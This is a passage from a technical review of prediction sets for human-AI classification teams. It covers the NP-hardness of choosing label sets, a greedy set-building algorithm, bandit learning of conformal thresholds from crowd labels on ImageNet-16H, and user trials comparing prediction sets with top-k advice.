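| {1, 2} | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.41 |
| {1, 3} | 1/2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.49 |

The best set is {2, 3}, which leaves out the most probable label. When label 1 is true, the expert correctly picks it from the full list a third of the time. Removing it loses those correct answers, which lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points, but prevents every error when 2 or 3 is true, which raises accuracy by 24 points. Conformal prediction can't produce this set because it cuts the ranking at some point and keeps the labels above the cut. The best set it can produce is the full list, so it can't help this expert with this image.

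Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, describe the same effect with driving routes. Alice likes the first of three routes best but confuses it with the second, and so picks it only 90% of the time. If a navigation app offers only the first and third routes, Alice always picks the first. The app in this example keeps the best route, but a system that recommends labels has no access to the true label, so any label it drops to prevent confusion may be the right one.

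This uncertainty also separates the problem from assortment optimization, a similar retail problem in which a seller decides which products to offer. De Toni and colleagues compare labels to products, accuracy to revenue and the true label to the customer's type. In the closest version of the retail problem, the seller knows the customer's type and can choose products accordingly.

### Why the best set is hard to find

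With three labels, a designer can check all seven non-empty sets. Ten labels allow 1,023 sets and the 16 labels of ImageNet-16H allow 65,535, which a computer can still check one by one. Fifty labels allow about 10¹⁵, which is too many to check this way.

De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard. If an algorithm could always find it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of labels, then a large family of other hard problems could also be solved in polynomial time. Computer scientists believe that no such algorithms exist for these problems, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

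The proof starts from one of these hard problems. A graph is a collection of points, some of them joined by lines, and a clique is a group of points in which every pair is joined. Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of k points is hard in general. The proof turns any graph into a labelling task:

1. Each point becomes a label, and all n labels are equally probable.
2. If a line joins two labels, the expert never confuses them.
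3. When a label is true, the expert picks at random among that label and all the labels not joined to it.

If a set of k labels forms a clique, the expert never confuses any two of them and is right whenever the set holds the true label, so the expected accuracy is k/n. Conversely, any set with an expected accuracy of at least k/n contains a clique of at least k labels. One can find it by repeatedly removing the label that the expert confuses with the most others in the set, until no confusion remains. The proof shows that no removal lowers the expected accuracy, so the remaining clique has at least k labels.

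For example, suppose the labels are cat, dog, deer and ship, and the expert's only errors are confusing dog with cat and dog with deer. Given all four labels, the expert is right a third of the time for dogs, half the time for cats and for deer, and always for ships, an average of 58%. Removing dog leaves a clique of three labels that the expert never confuses with one another, and the expected accuracy rises to 75%, although the expert now gets every dog wrong. A method that could quickly find the most accurate set for every such task could also be used to quickly find the largest clique in every graph.

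Finding a nearly optimal set is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an accuracy within a factor of n^(1 − ε) of the best, for any ε above zero, where n is the number of labels. This is almost as bad as having no guarantee, because recommending only the most probable label already comes within a factor of n. That label is true with probability at least 1/n, and no set can be more than 100% accurate.

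These results concern the worst case over all possible confusion matrices. The problem may be much easier for real confusion matrices, and De Toni and colleagues suspect that an efficient algorithm could guarantee a good approximation under certain conditions.

### Two helpful properties that are missing

Designers of approximation algorithms often rely on two properties, monotonicity and submodularity. Accuracy would be monotone if adding a label to the set never lowered it. This differs from the monotonicity assumption about experts, which concerns only sets that contain the true label. Accuracy would be submodular if it had diminishing returns, meaning that adding a label to a set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the first.

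A second example from De Toni and colleagues has neither property. The probabilities are again 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the expert behaves as before when label 2 or 3 is true. But when label 1 is true, the expert picks it only 20% of the time and each of the others 40% of the time.

| Set | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| {1} | 0.400 |
| {1, 2} | 0.343 |
| {1, 3} | 0.283 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.440 |

Adding label 2 to {1} lowers accuracy, and then adding label 3 raises it above its level for {1}, so accuracy is not monotone. Label 3 lowers accuracy by 11.7 points when added to {1} but raises it by 9.7 points when added to {1, 2}, the opposite of diminishing returns. This is because the first label added to {1} already makes the expert miss most of the cases where label 1 is true, so a second causes fewer new errors on those cases. An algorithm that stops as soon as no single addition helps would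 stop at {1} and miss the better full list.

### The greedy algorithm

De Toni and colleagues propose an algorithm that builds a separate set for each image. It estimates the expert's accuracy with a set S as

estimated accuracy = sum, over every label y in S, of f(y) × C(y, y) / (sum of C(y, y′) over every label y′ in S)

Here f(y) is the classifier's calibrated score for y, and C is the expert's confusion matrix, as before. This is the calculation from the three-label table, with the classifier's scores in place of the true probabilities. The algorithm then works as follows:

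1. Rank the L labels by the classifier's scores.
2. In round k, consider only the top k labels. Start with an empty set and add whichever label gives the highest estimated accuracy, even if every addition would lower it. Continue until the set holds all k labels.
3. Run a round for every k from 1 to L, and recommend the set with the highest estimated accuracy among all those built in any round.

Suppose the classifier scores dog at 0.5, cat at 0.3 and frog at 0.2. The expert can't tell cats from dogs, answering "cat" and "dog" equally often for both, but never mistakes a frog. The algorithm builds these sets:

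| Round | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {dog}: 0.50 | | |
| 2 | {dog}: 0.50 | {dog, cat}: 0.40 | |
| 3 | {dog}: 0.50 | {dog, frog}: 0.70 | {dog, frog, cat}: 0.60 |

It recommends {dog, frog}, leaving out the second-ranked label, cat. The best set taken from the top of the ranking is the full list, with 0.60, which is ten points lower. However, with {dog, frog} the expert will be wrong whenever the animal is a cat.

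The algorithm runs for L rounds. In each round it adds up to L labels, and for each addition it tries up to L candidates. Estimating the gain from one candidate takes up to L operations, so the total is on the order of L⁴ operations. The algorithm scores 816 candidate sets for 16 labels, and for 50 labels it scores 22,100 of the about 10¹⁵ possible sets.

The guarantee holds because round k always ends with the top k labels, so the algorithm compares every set that a cut through the ranking could produce. The set it recommends therefore never has a lower estimated accuracy than the set from any conformal rule that ranks labels in the same order. The algorithm also compares the top label by itself, which corresponds to the classifier alone, and the full list, which corresponds to the expert alone, so the recommended set's estimated accuracy is never lower than either of theirs.

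All of this concerns estimated accuracy, so greedy sets may be worse than conformal ones if the scores are badly calibrated or the expert doesn't choose as the model predicts. Greedy sets also lack the coverage guarantee that conformal sets have.

The algorithm cannot solve the three-label example that motivated it. A set with one label leaves the expert no choice, so its estimated accuracy is that label's score. The first label added in every round is therefore the top-ranked one (unless scores are tied), and the algorithm never removes it. For the three-label image, it recommends {1, 2, 3}, with an accuracy of 0.49, and never evaluates {2, 3}. It can skip a tempting label only if that label ranks below the top one.

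This limitation seems to matter little in practice. In De Toni and colleagues' simulations with 10 and 16 labels, searching every possible set gave the same accuracy as the greedy algorithm. Sets without the top label must have been better too rarely, or by too little, to affect the average. With lists this short, a designer could also run the exhaustive search. De Toni and colleagues report no such comparison for 25 and 50 labels, where the greedy algorithm is most useful.

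### Results on artificial tasks

The artificial tasks had 20 features per case, only four of them informative about the label. The simulated expert's confusion matrix came from a second trained model. To weaken the expert, De Toni and colleagues mixed random noise into one of the informative features in that model's training data. The noise weight γ runs from 0 to 1, and at γ = 1 noise replaces the feature. The table shows results for the lowest and highest of the four γ values they tested, on tasks with ten labels. The conformal column gives the result for the most accurate of four scoring rules (1 − score, APS, RAPS and SAPS).

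| Noise weight γ | Classifier alone | Simulated expert alone | With the best conformal sets | With the greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.281 | 0.341 | 0.364 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.588 | 0.605 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.693 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.883 | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.214 | 0.316 | 0.348 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.525 | 0.567 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.382 | 0.734 | 0.782 |
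| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.452 | 0.896 | 0.936 |

Greedy sets give higher accuracy in every row, by one to two points with the better experts and three to five with the worse ones. The practical difference is largest in the last row, where the expert alone is right 45% of the time and the classifier alone 90%. There, the expert adds nothing to the classifier's accuracy with conformal sets but almost four points with greedy sets.

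The greedy sets' lead grows with the number of labels. At γ = 1 and with the 0.5 classifier, it is 4.2 points with 10 labels, 8.8 with 25 and 9.6 with 50. With 50 labels and greedy sets, the γ = 1 expert is about as accurate as the γ = 0.7 expert (0.665 and 0.657), though far less accurate alone (0.296 and 0.409).

The way the tasks are built probably explains this. The program that generates them places groups of cases at the corners of a cube-like shape with one dimension per informative feature, so some labels may differ mainly in the feature that the noise destroys. The expert would then confuse those labels with each other but still tell them apart from the rest. An algorithm that can drop one label of a pair is well suited to errors concentrated on a few pairs.

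De Toni and colleagues give the same explanation for the advantage, that the greedy sets are less likely to include the labels the expert would mistake for the true one. For four labels in one of the tasks, they measured how often a set contained both the true label and the wrong label that the expert most often confuses with it. Conformal sets did so two to three times as often as greedy sets, even though the greedy sets were larger overall.

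### Results on ImageNet-16H

De Toni and colleagues again simulated the expert on ImageNet-16H, this time using labels that real people had given without help. They used 800 images for calibration and 400 for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

| Noise level ω | Classifier alone | Expert alone (simulated) | Expert with the best conformal sets (simulated) | Expert with the greedy sets (simulated) |
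|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| 95 | 0.895 | 0.859 | 0.946 | 0.951 |
| 110 | 0.857 | 0.771 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| 125 | 0.792 | 0.603 | 0.860 | 0.874 |

With a shortlist, the simulated expert is more accurate than either the expert or the classifier alone at every noise level, but most of the gain comes from having any shortlist. At ω = 125, conformal sets put the expert 6.8 points ahead of the classifier, and greedy sets add 1.4 points. At the mildest distortion, greedy sets add nothing. Their leads over conformal sets at ω = 95 and 110 are about two images in 400, no larger than the standard deviation of the greedy results across the ten splits.

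At the three milder levels, the choice of conformal rule matters more than the switch to greedy sets. The 1 − score rule is the best of the four conformal rules at every level. At ω = 110, it beats APS by 1.7 points, and the greedy sets beat it by 0.6. A designer using APS could therefore get most of the greedy sets' improvement by changing the scoring rule, without a confusion matrix.

The comparison favours conformal prediction by using the α that worked best on the test images. It also favours the greedy algorithm, because the simulated expert chooses labels using the same formula and confusion matrix that the algorithm uses to score sets, and a real expert would not match them so exactly.

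Unlike a single threshold, the greedy algorithm can skip labels and adjust the size of each set to the expert. The results don't show how much of its lead comes from each ability. Suppose two images have identical scores, but the expert easily distinguishes the top two labels of the first image and confuses those of the second. A threshold gives both images sets of the same size, while the greedy algorithm can offer two labels for the first image and only one for the second. De Toni and colleagues acknowledge that part of the lead may come from using information about the expert that the conformal scores lack, and they suggest building that information into the scores.

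### Coverage as a guide to accuracy

Because team accuracy is coverage multiplied by the expert's accuracy on covered cases, a system with lower coverage can still come out ahead. This happened on the hardest artificial task, with the 0.3 classifier and γ = 0.3:

| Sets | Coverage | Expert's accuracy on covered cases | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − score rule | 0.637 | 0.53 | 0.340 |
| Greedy | 0.502 | 0.73 | 0.364 |

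The greedy sets miss the true label half the time, but when they include it, the expert can rule out the other labels. On ImageNet-16H at ω = 95 and ω = 110, the greedy and 1 − score sets include the true label equally often, yet the simulated expert is slightly more accurate with the greedy sets. Conformal rules also differ in how well the expert can rule out the other labels. At ω = 125, SAPS sets include the true label 3.4 points more often than APS sets but make the expert only 0.3 points more accurate.

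De Toni and colleagues conclude that coverage may be a bad proxy for the expert's accuracy. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, that the value of conformal sets for human decisions is hard to establish because coverage guarantees have no clear relationship to people's goals and strategies. A designer therefore has to measure or predict what the expert does with the sets.

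### The choice model against real choices

The greedy algorithm's gains all depend on the choice model. In the comparison described earlier, De Toni and colleagues tested this model against real people's choices on ImageNet-16H. The model tended to overestimate accuracy, but its estimates followed the right trend as α changed. The comparison covered every threshold that one calibration set allows under the 1 − score rule.

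This is stronger support for using the model to choose a threshold than for using it to build greedy sets. All the sets in the comparison came from cutting the ranking, so none skipped a label as {dog, frog} does. A threshold search also works if the model gets only the overall trend right, whereas the greedy algorithm needs correct predictions for particular combinations of labels. If the model is wrong about which labels people confuse in a given image, the algorithm may remove the true label with no benefit.

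De Toni and colleagues therefore recommend developing methods that learn good sets from people's actual choices, without a choice model. They suggest starting from combinatorial bandits, algorithms that repeatedly try combinations of options and learn from the results. This is harder than learning a single threshold because there are so many possible sets. Two later systems still control their sets with one adjustable number. Paat and Shen use conformal sets with several experts, and *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) restricts the actions a person can take at each step of a longer task.

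## A study with real people: learning the threshold and enforcing the set

The simulations and the greedy algorithm rely on a formula for how people choose from a set. Two of the four researchers behind the original search, Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez, dropped this formula in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. They showed prediction sets to 2,751 people, recorded the labels these people picked, and developed an algorithm that learns a good threshold from those choices. They also compared strict systems, which require people to choose from the set, with lenient ones, which let them choose any label.

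### Two assumptions in place of the choice model

A calibration set of m images allows m thresholds, and measuring people's accuracy at each one separately would take a great many answers. The researchers reduce that number by assuming that how people answer with one set of labels is evidence of how they would answer with another. They make two such assumptions, both about a smaller set S and a larger set S′ for the same image, where S′ includes every label in S and both include the true label.

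Interventional monotonicity concerns average success:

P(right with S) ≥ P(right with S′)

If 70 of 100 people pick the true label from {cat, dog, deer}, at least 70 of another 100 similar people should pick it from {cat, dog}, apart from chance variation.

Counterfactual monotonicity makes the same comparison for one person on one occasion. Anyone who correctly picks cat from {cat, dog, deer} would also have picked it from {cat, dog}, with everything else unchanged. It follows that someone who wrongly picks dog from {cat, dog} would also have been wrong with {cat, dog, deer}.

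If counterfactual monotonicity holds for everyone, interventional monotonicity must hold too, but the reverse is not true. Suppose 70 of 100 people would be right with three labels and 80 with two. The average rises, as interventional monotonicity requires. But the shorter list might have helped 15 people and misled five of the original 70, perhaps because they took seeing "dog" on such a short list as a hint, and counterfactual monotonicity would then fail for those five.

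Both assumptions are weaker than the choice model, because they give only the direction of the effect and not its size.

Only interventional monotonicity can be tested directly. Researchers can give the two sets to two similar groups, but they can't show one person the same photograph for the first time twice. An experiment could still disprove counterfactual monotonicity, because if smaller sets made people less accurate on average, the assumption would be false for some of them.

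### How the researchers collected 194,407 labels

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online service for studies, and paid them £9 an hour. The participants labelled all 1,200 ImageNet-16H photographs at noise level 110. The classifier was the fine-tuned VGG-19 network from the earlier simulations. The researchers set aside 120 random images for calibration. The classifier had an accuracy of 0.848 on the other 1,080, and people working alone reached 0.760.

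The researchers paired each image with every set that the classifier's ranking could produce: the top label, the top two, and so on up to all 16. They spread the resulting 19,200 pairs over 715 questionnaires. Each participant gave about 71 labels on average.

In the strict version, the question listed only the labels in the set. The lenient version added an "Other" option that let participants pick any remaining label, much like the system Babbar, Bhatt and Weller had proposed. When a threshold left a set empty, the study treated both versions as giving the participant the full list.

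The lenient version received far fewer answers than the strict one. *Should I stay or should I show?*, which reuses the lenient answers, reports 16 per image, one for each set size. That makes 19,200 lenient answers and leaves about 175,000 strict ones, or roughly nine for each combination of image and set. Estimates for the lenient version are therefore much less precise.

Because the study covered every possible set, the researchers could calculate people's accuracy at any threshold afterwards. They could also test a learning algorithm by replaying the recorded answers, without recruiting more participants.

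### Accuracy by set size and difficulty

To test interventional monotonicity, the researchers sorted the images into five equal groups by how often people labelled them correctly. They also split the participants into a more accurate half and a less accurate half. Within each group, they compared accuracy across set sizes, using only sets that contained the true label. They left out one-label sets, where participants could only choose the true label.

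The table shows how far accuracy ranged between sets of two labels and sets of 16. The values are approximate because they come from the scales of the published plots.

| Images | All participants | Less accurate half | More accurate half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest fifth | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Second-hardest fifth | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.75 to 0.9 |
| Middle fifth | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.92 to 0.98 |

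People were more accurate with smaller sets, except on the easiest two fifths of the images, where they were almost always right whatever the set. Accuracy varied with set size by about 30 percentage points on the hard images and about six on the middle fifth.

The researchers call this strong evidence for interventional monotonicity, but the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of small sets. A two-label set contains the true label only if the classifier ranks that label first or second, while the full list always contains it. The averages for small sets therefore leave out the images that are hardest for the classifier, many of which may also be hard for people. Sorting the images by difficulty reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Comparing different sets for the same image would avoid the problem, but the researchers had too few answers per image to do this reliably.

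### Learning the threshold from each answer

The learning algorithm treats the choice of threshold as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines, or arms, by playing them. Each threshold is an arm. In each round, a person picks a label for a new image from the set that one threshold gives. The system then receives the true label, and the reward is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not.

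Regret measures the cost of learning. It is the expected number of correct labels lost by not using the best threshold from the start:

R(T) = T × A(α*) − (A(α₁) + A(α₂) + … + A(α_T))

Here T is the number of rounds, α* is the best threshold, and A(α) is people's accuracy with threshold α. If the best threshold gives an accuracy of 0.90 and the system spends 100 rounds on one that gives 0.80, regret grows by ten labels.

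A standard algorithm for such problems, successive elimination, tries every arm once per pass. It then drops any arm whose average reward is clearly below another's. With 120 thresholds, each pass takes 120 images. The researchers' version, counterfactual successive elimination, needs only about seven:

1. Take the median of the thresholds that have no outcome yet in this pass, and show a person its set for a new image.
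2. Use the answer and the true label to work out what would have happened with other thresholds.
3. Repeat with the median of the thresholds that are left, until every threshold has an outcome.
4. Update the averages, drop the thresholds that are clearly worse, and begin another pass.

Suppose there are seven thresholds and the image shows a cat, which the classifier ranks second, after dog. The algorithm starts with the median, α = 0.20, and the person chooses from {dog, cat, deer}. The table shows what happens next if the person picks cat and if they pick deer.

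| α | Set | If the person picks cat | If the person picks deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | dog, cat, deer, frog, bird | unknown | wrong, by monotonicity |
| 0.10 | dog, cat, deer, frog | unknown | wrong, by monotonicity |
| 0.15 | dog, cat, deer, frog | unknown | wrong, by monotonicity |
| **0.20** | **dog, cat, deer** | **right, observed** | **wrong, observed** |
| 0.25 | dog, cat | right, by monotonicity | unknown |
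| 0.30 | dog | wrong, cat is missing | wrong, cat is missing |
| 0.35 | dog | wrong, cat is missing | wrong, cat is missing |

If the person answers correctly, three thresholds remain unknown, and the algorithm shows the next person a new image with the set for α = 0.10. If the person answers incorrectly, only α = 0.25 remains unknown, because a person who picked deer might have picked cat from a list without deer. If the set at 0.20 had lacked the true label, the set at every larger α would have lacked it too, because the sets are nested. Each answer therefore determines the outcome for at least half of the unknown thresholds, including the one tried.

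Among sets that contain the true label, successes can be inferred from a right answer only for smaller sets, and failures can be inferred from a wrong answer only for larger ones. This imbalance can distort the averages. The published steps also count an empty set as a failure, although people in the study chose from the full list when the set was empty. People's accuracy at the learned threshold is therefore better evidence for the method than the theory behind it.

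### The regret bounds

The researchers prove that after t rounds, out of a planned T, the expected regret of their algorithm is at most of the order of

√(t × log m × log T)

For standard bandit algorithms, the corresponding bound is

√(m × t × log T)

The new bound depends on log m, where the old one depends on m, the number of thresholds, so the researchers call the improvement exponential. With 120 thresholds and 1,080 rounds, and ignoring the omitted constants, the new formula gives about 190 lost labels and the old one about 950. The new bound is a fifth as large but still loose, because losing 190 labels would lower accuracy by almost 18 percentage points, twice the gap between the classifier and people working alone.

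The replays are more informative. The researchers ran each of six algorithms 30 times on the recorded answers for the 1,080 images. Two were the standard successive elimination and UCB1, which always tries the threshold that could still plausibly be the best. Two others inferred only that an expert answers wrongly if the set omits the true label and gives the same answer if the set is the same, neither of which requires monotonicity. The last two also used counterfactual monotonicity and clearly had the lowest regret. Of these two, the UCB1 version did better, although the researchers have no regret bound for it.

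Successive elimination was slow to settle on one threshold. It drops a threshold only if its average is more than two margins below another's, where the margin is √(2 × log T / n) after n outcomes. Even with 1,080 outcomes for every threshold, the margin would be about 11 percentage points, so only thresholds at least 23 points worse would be dropped. The algorithm therefore ended with a group of thresholds, and the researchers report their average accuracy. Both that average and the accuracy at the single threshold UCB1 found were higher than the accuracy at the older search's threshold.

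### When monotonicity fails

The researchers also altered their data to test how much the algorithms depend on monotonicity. For a chosen share of the images, they took the right and wrong answers people had given with covered sets and randomly shuffled them among those sets, so that a small set was no more likely than a large one to go with a right answer.

They did this for 30%, 60% and all of the images. The more images they shuffled, the further accuracy at the learned threshold fell below accuracy at the best one. With every image shuffled, accuracy was 3.8% lower at the threshold the UCB1 version found than at the best threshold.

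That is a modest loss for so much disruption, but it could still eliminate a narrow advantage over the classifier. Shuffling makes set size irrelevant but doesn't make small sets harmful, so the test doesn't cover experts whom a shorter list systematically misleads.

The result also weakens one of the researchers' arguments. They suggest that counterfactual monotonicity may hold for this task, based on the good performance of the algorithms that assume it. If these algorithms still work fairly well when the assumption is badly wrong, their performance is weak evidence for it.

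### Whether people with the best threshold beat the classifier

To achieve complementarity, people using the strict system had to be more accurate than the classifier alone, which scored 0.848. They very probably were, by a few percentage points at most. This conclusion relies on indirect evidence because the researchers plot accuracy at the best threshold but don't give the number.

Part of it comes from the lenient answers. *Should I stay or should I show?* calculates people's accuracy with the lenient sets at three values of α on 240 test images, which people working alone got right 77.2% of the time.

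| α | Average labels per set | Images with one label (of 1,200) | Images with all 16 labels (of 1,200) | Accuracy with lenient sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.05 | 664 | 387 | about 80.5% |
| 0.02 | 3.75 | 735 | 169 | about 80.5% |
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 804 | 2 | about 85.5% |

At α = 0.05, the lenient system's accuracy was already slightly above the classifier's 84.8%, and the strict system did better than the lenient one at every competitive threshold. However, with 240 images and one answer each, the standard error is about 2.3 points, and the classifier's accuracy on those images may not be exactly 84.8%.

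The set sizes show how little people needed to contribute. Suppose coverage at α = 0.05 is 95%, so 950 of 1,000 images have the true label in their set. About 670 of the 1,000 sets contain a single label, which a strict system accepts automatically. To reach 848 right answers, people would have to pick the true label for 64% to 69% of the covered images whose sets have several labels, depending on how many of the 50 uncovered images have one-label sets. People working alone chose correctly from all 16 labels 76% of the time. Images with multi-label sets are probably harder than average, but most of those sets have only two or three labels.

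*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* uses the same strict answers but constructs its sets differently, so that accuracy at the best threshold cannot fall below that of the classifier alone. The paper describes restricting people's choice as enabling complementarity, but it also shows accuracy only in plots, without giving the figures.

The highest mark on the original plot's scale is 0.875 and the marks are 0.025 apart, so the curve is very unlikely to have reached 0.90. The lead over the classifier was therefore at most about five points, and the lead over people working alone was larger, probably around ten points.

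### Strict against lenient

In the study, the strict system gave higher accuracy than the lenient one at every competitive threshold, even though the lenient system lets a person who notices that the true label is missing choose it anyway. At very large values of α, where most sets are empty, their accuracies converge.

To explain the difference, the researchers counted two kinds of lenient answer at each threshold. In the first, the person found the true label even though the set lacked it. In the second, the person wrongly chose a label outside a set that contained the true one. The first kind was consistently less common.

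The counts alone don't prove that leniency lowers accuracy, because some people who rejected a good set would have picked a wrong label even if they had been restricted to it. Suppose there are 24 rescues and 72 mistaken rejections. If half of the 72 would have been right under a strict system, leniency loses 36 correct answers and gains 24. If only a quarter would have been right, it loses 18 and still gains 24, so accuracy rises. The direct comparison of accuracy shows that the first case is closer to what happened.

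One-label sets may account for part of the loss, because a strict system always uses the classifier's label for them. In a later experiment for *Should I stay or should I show?*, people labelled 20 ImageNet-16H images and saw lenient sets for some of them. When an algorithm decided which images came with a set, people were right 80% of the time. The researchers calculated that replacing people's answers with the classifier's top label whenever a set appeared would have raised accuracy to 82%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.058). For one-label sets alone, the advantage of using the classifier's label was statistically significant.

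The comparison might turn out differently with better experts. The participants were almost nine points less accurate than the classifier, so their disagreements with it were often mistaken. The study included no specialists who were more accurate than the classifier or who knew something about the case that was missing from its input. Such specialists should make more rescues and fewer mistaken rejections.

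### The objection about the expert's agency

Under a strict system, an expert who recognises the true label can't choose it if the shortlist omits it. In medicine, a doctor could be responsible for a diagnosis that the software didn't allow them to change. Higher average accuracy doesn't remove this objection, which is about who controls the decision in an individual case.

Straitouri and colleagues anticipated this objection in the original proposal. They reply that experts, such as pilots, already use many systems that restrict their choices in normal operation. They add that this doesn't mean experts should be unable to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* repeats the comparison with aviation, where automated systems monitor the surroundings and prevent pilots from taking certain actions.

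The aviation example shows that restricting a skilled person can be acceptable, but a flight system blocks an action because it would be dangerous in the current conditions, while a prediction set blocks a label because a classifier gave it a low score. The designer of the prediction set knows in advance that some of the blocked labels will be right. At α = 0.05, the set excludes the correct label in about one case in 20, and a flight system that blocked the correct action that often would be hard to defend.

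The off switch addresses the objection more directly, but the study didn't include one, so nobody has shown that it would work. If experts can use it whenever they disagree with the set, the system is lenient again, and they have to recognise when the true label is missing. The participants in this study did that too poorly for the freedom to improve their accuracy. If experts may use the switch only in extreme circumstances, it won't help in ordinary cases where the set is wrong. A switch would improve accuracy only if experts used it mainly when the set omitted the true label. That is more likely when they have information of their own, such as a patient's history, than when they and the classifier both have only a blurred photograph.

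In the experiment for *Should I stay or should I show?*, participants who controlled when they got help asked for it less often than would have been good for them. Half of the participants decided for themselves when to see a prediction set, up to a limit of 6 or 14 of the 20 images. The others saw a set whenever the algorithm expected it to help. Those who decided for themselves requested an average of 3.7 sets when allowed 6, and 6.0 when allowed 14. They were right 77% of the time, compared with 80% for the others (p = 0.025).

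The same experiment partly supports the objection. In a second task, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, with a single recommended label as the advice. They followed it 96% of the time when they had asked for it but only 85% when it appeared unasked. They also trusted the system less when the advice was unasked, by their own report, and letting the algorithm decide when to show it did not improve accuracy. With the image sets, the two groups followed the advice about equally often. Imposed help can therefore lose some of its value because people resist it. A strict system prevents them from rejecting the advice, but outside a paid study they might refuse to use the system at all.

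Paid workers labelling blurred pictures were more accurate with the strict system, and little is at stake when it blocks a right answer. For a doctor or a judge, a wrong answer that the system forces on someone who knew better may matter more than an error the person makes freely. The average accuracy in this study counts both errors equally, so it doesn't show whether the strict system is better in such cases. A later framework limits how often forced errors occur.

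### What the study leaves open

The study used one task, one classifier, one level of noise and one calibration set. The researchers acknowledge that the results may not generalise and call for studies with specialists such as doctors. They also point out that such studies would be expensive. Theirs cost £7,150 with crowd workers, and nearly 200,000 labels from doctors would cost far more.

Every image also had a known true label, which the learning algorithm needs after each answer. The researchers argue that grouping 207 detailed ImageNet categories into 16 broad ones removes almost all disagreement about the right label. In many real tasks, the true label becomes known late or never, or specialists disagree about it. For those tasks, a designer could run the algorithm only on cases with settled labels and would have to fix the threshold before the system goes into use. The regret bound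 doesn't show how likely the algorithm is to have found the best threshold by that point, and the researchers leave that question to future work.

The method also assumes that new images and new people resemble those in the study. If they don't, the system may have to learn the threshold again from new answers.

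## Trials in which the set is only advice

People in the large ImageNet-16H study were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could ignore it. That comparison doesn't show whether a prediction set is better advice than a single label or a list of fixed length. Three trials tested this with people who saw the classifier's suggestions but could give any label.

### Sets against a single label or a fixed list

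In the first trial, reported in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller asked only 30 people to label 18 photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes. Half of them saw the classifier's top label, and the other half saw a conformal set built with the RAPS rule and a 90% coverage target. Both groups labeled 76% of the photographs correctly. On the hardest third, accuracy was 64% with the top label and 66% with the set.

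Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* that the trial had only 15 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a real difference. But the choice of photographs should have favoured the sets. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller picked a third of the photographs from cases in which the top label was wrong but the set contained the true one. People shown sets saw the true label every time, while those shown only the top label saw it for 12 of the 18 photographs.

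Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a much larger trial with 450 people and registered their plan in advance. The three tasks were to name the object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, to pick the emotion in a Reddit comment, and to say what kind of thing a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to, such as a company or a politician. In each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the classifier's top three labels and 50 saw a conformal set. The people with advice also saw how often such a list contains the right label, but no scores or ranking. Everyone learned the right answer after each response.

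Cresswell and colleagues measured how often the top three labels missed the true one on the calibration cases and used that rate as α for the conformal sets. The two kinds of advice therefore contained the true label about equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter on average.

| Task | Possible labels | Classifier alone | Coverage, top three | Coverage, conformal | Average conformal set |
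|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 20 | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

On all three tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than people with the top three labels and people without help. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, against 55.4% for people with the top three labels. Their advantage over people with the top three labels was 0.5 standard deviations for objects, 0.4 for emotions and 0.7 for names, and their advantage over people without help was 0.8 to 1.0. People with the top three labels were also more accurate than people without help on the two text tasks, but on the object photographs that difference could be chance (p = 0.1).

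Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label. For the same easy case, a top-three list includes at least two wrong labels. The trial's follow-up with two photograph classifiers fits this explanation. Replacing a classifier that was right 61.1% of the time with one that was right 83.3% of the time raised the coverage of both kinds of advice by a similar amount, but it helped people with conformal sets much more. The better classifier produced more single-label sets, while people with top-three lists still had three labels to read.

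In another follow-up, Cresswell and colleagues made the emotion sets longer without changing their target coverage. The average set grew from 2.49 labels to 2.77, and people's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about equally well with sets of a given size in both versions, so the loss seems to come from having fewer single-label sets. But the standard errors were 1.2 and 1.3 points, so the 2.2-point fall could also be due to chance.

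### Unfamiliar images

Zhang and colleagues gave people a much harder job, asking each of 599 participants to label 16 ImageNet photographs by choosing among 1,000 labels with the help of a search tool. One group had no advice. The others saw either the top label with its score, the top ten labels with their scores, or a conformal set with a coverage target of 95%. The set listed its labels in order of confidence, without scores.

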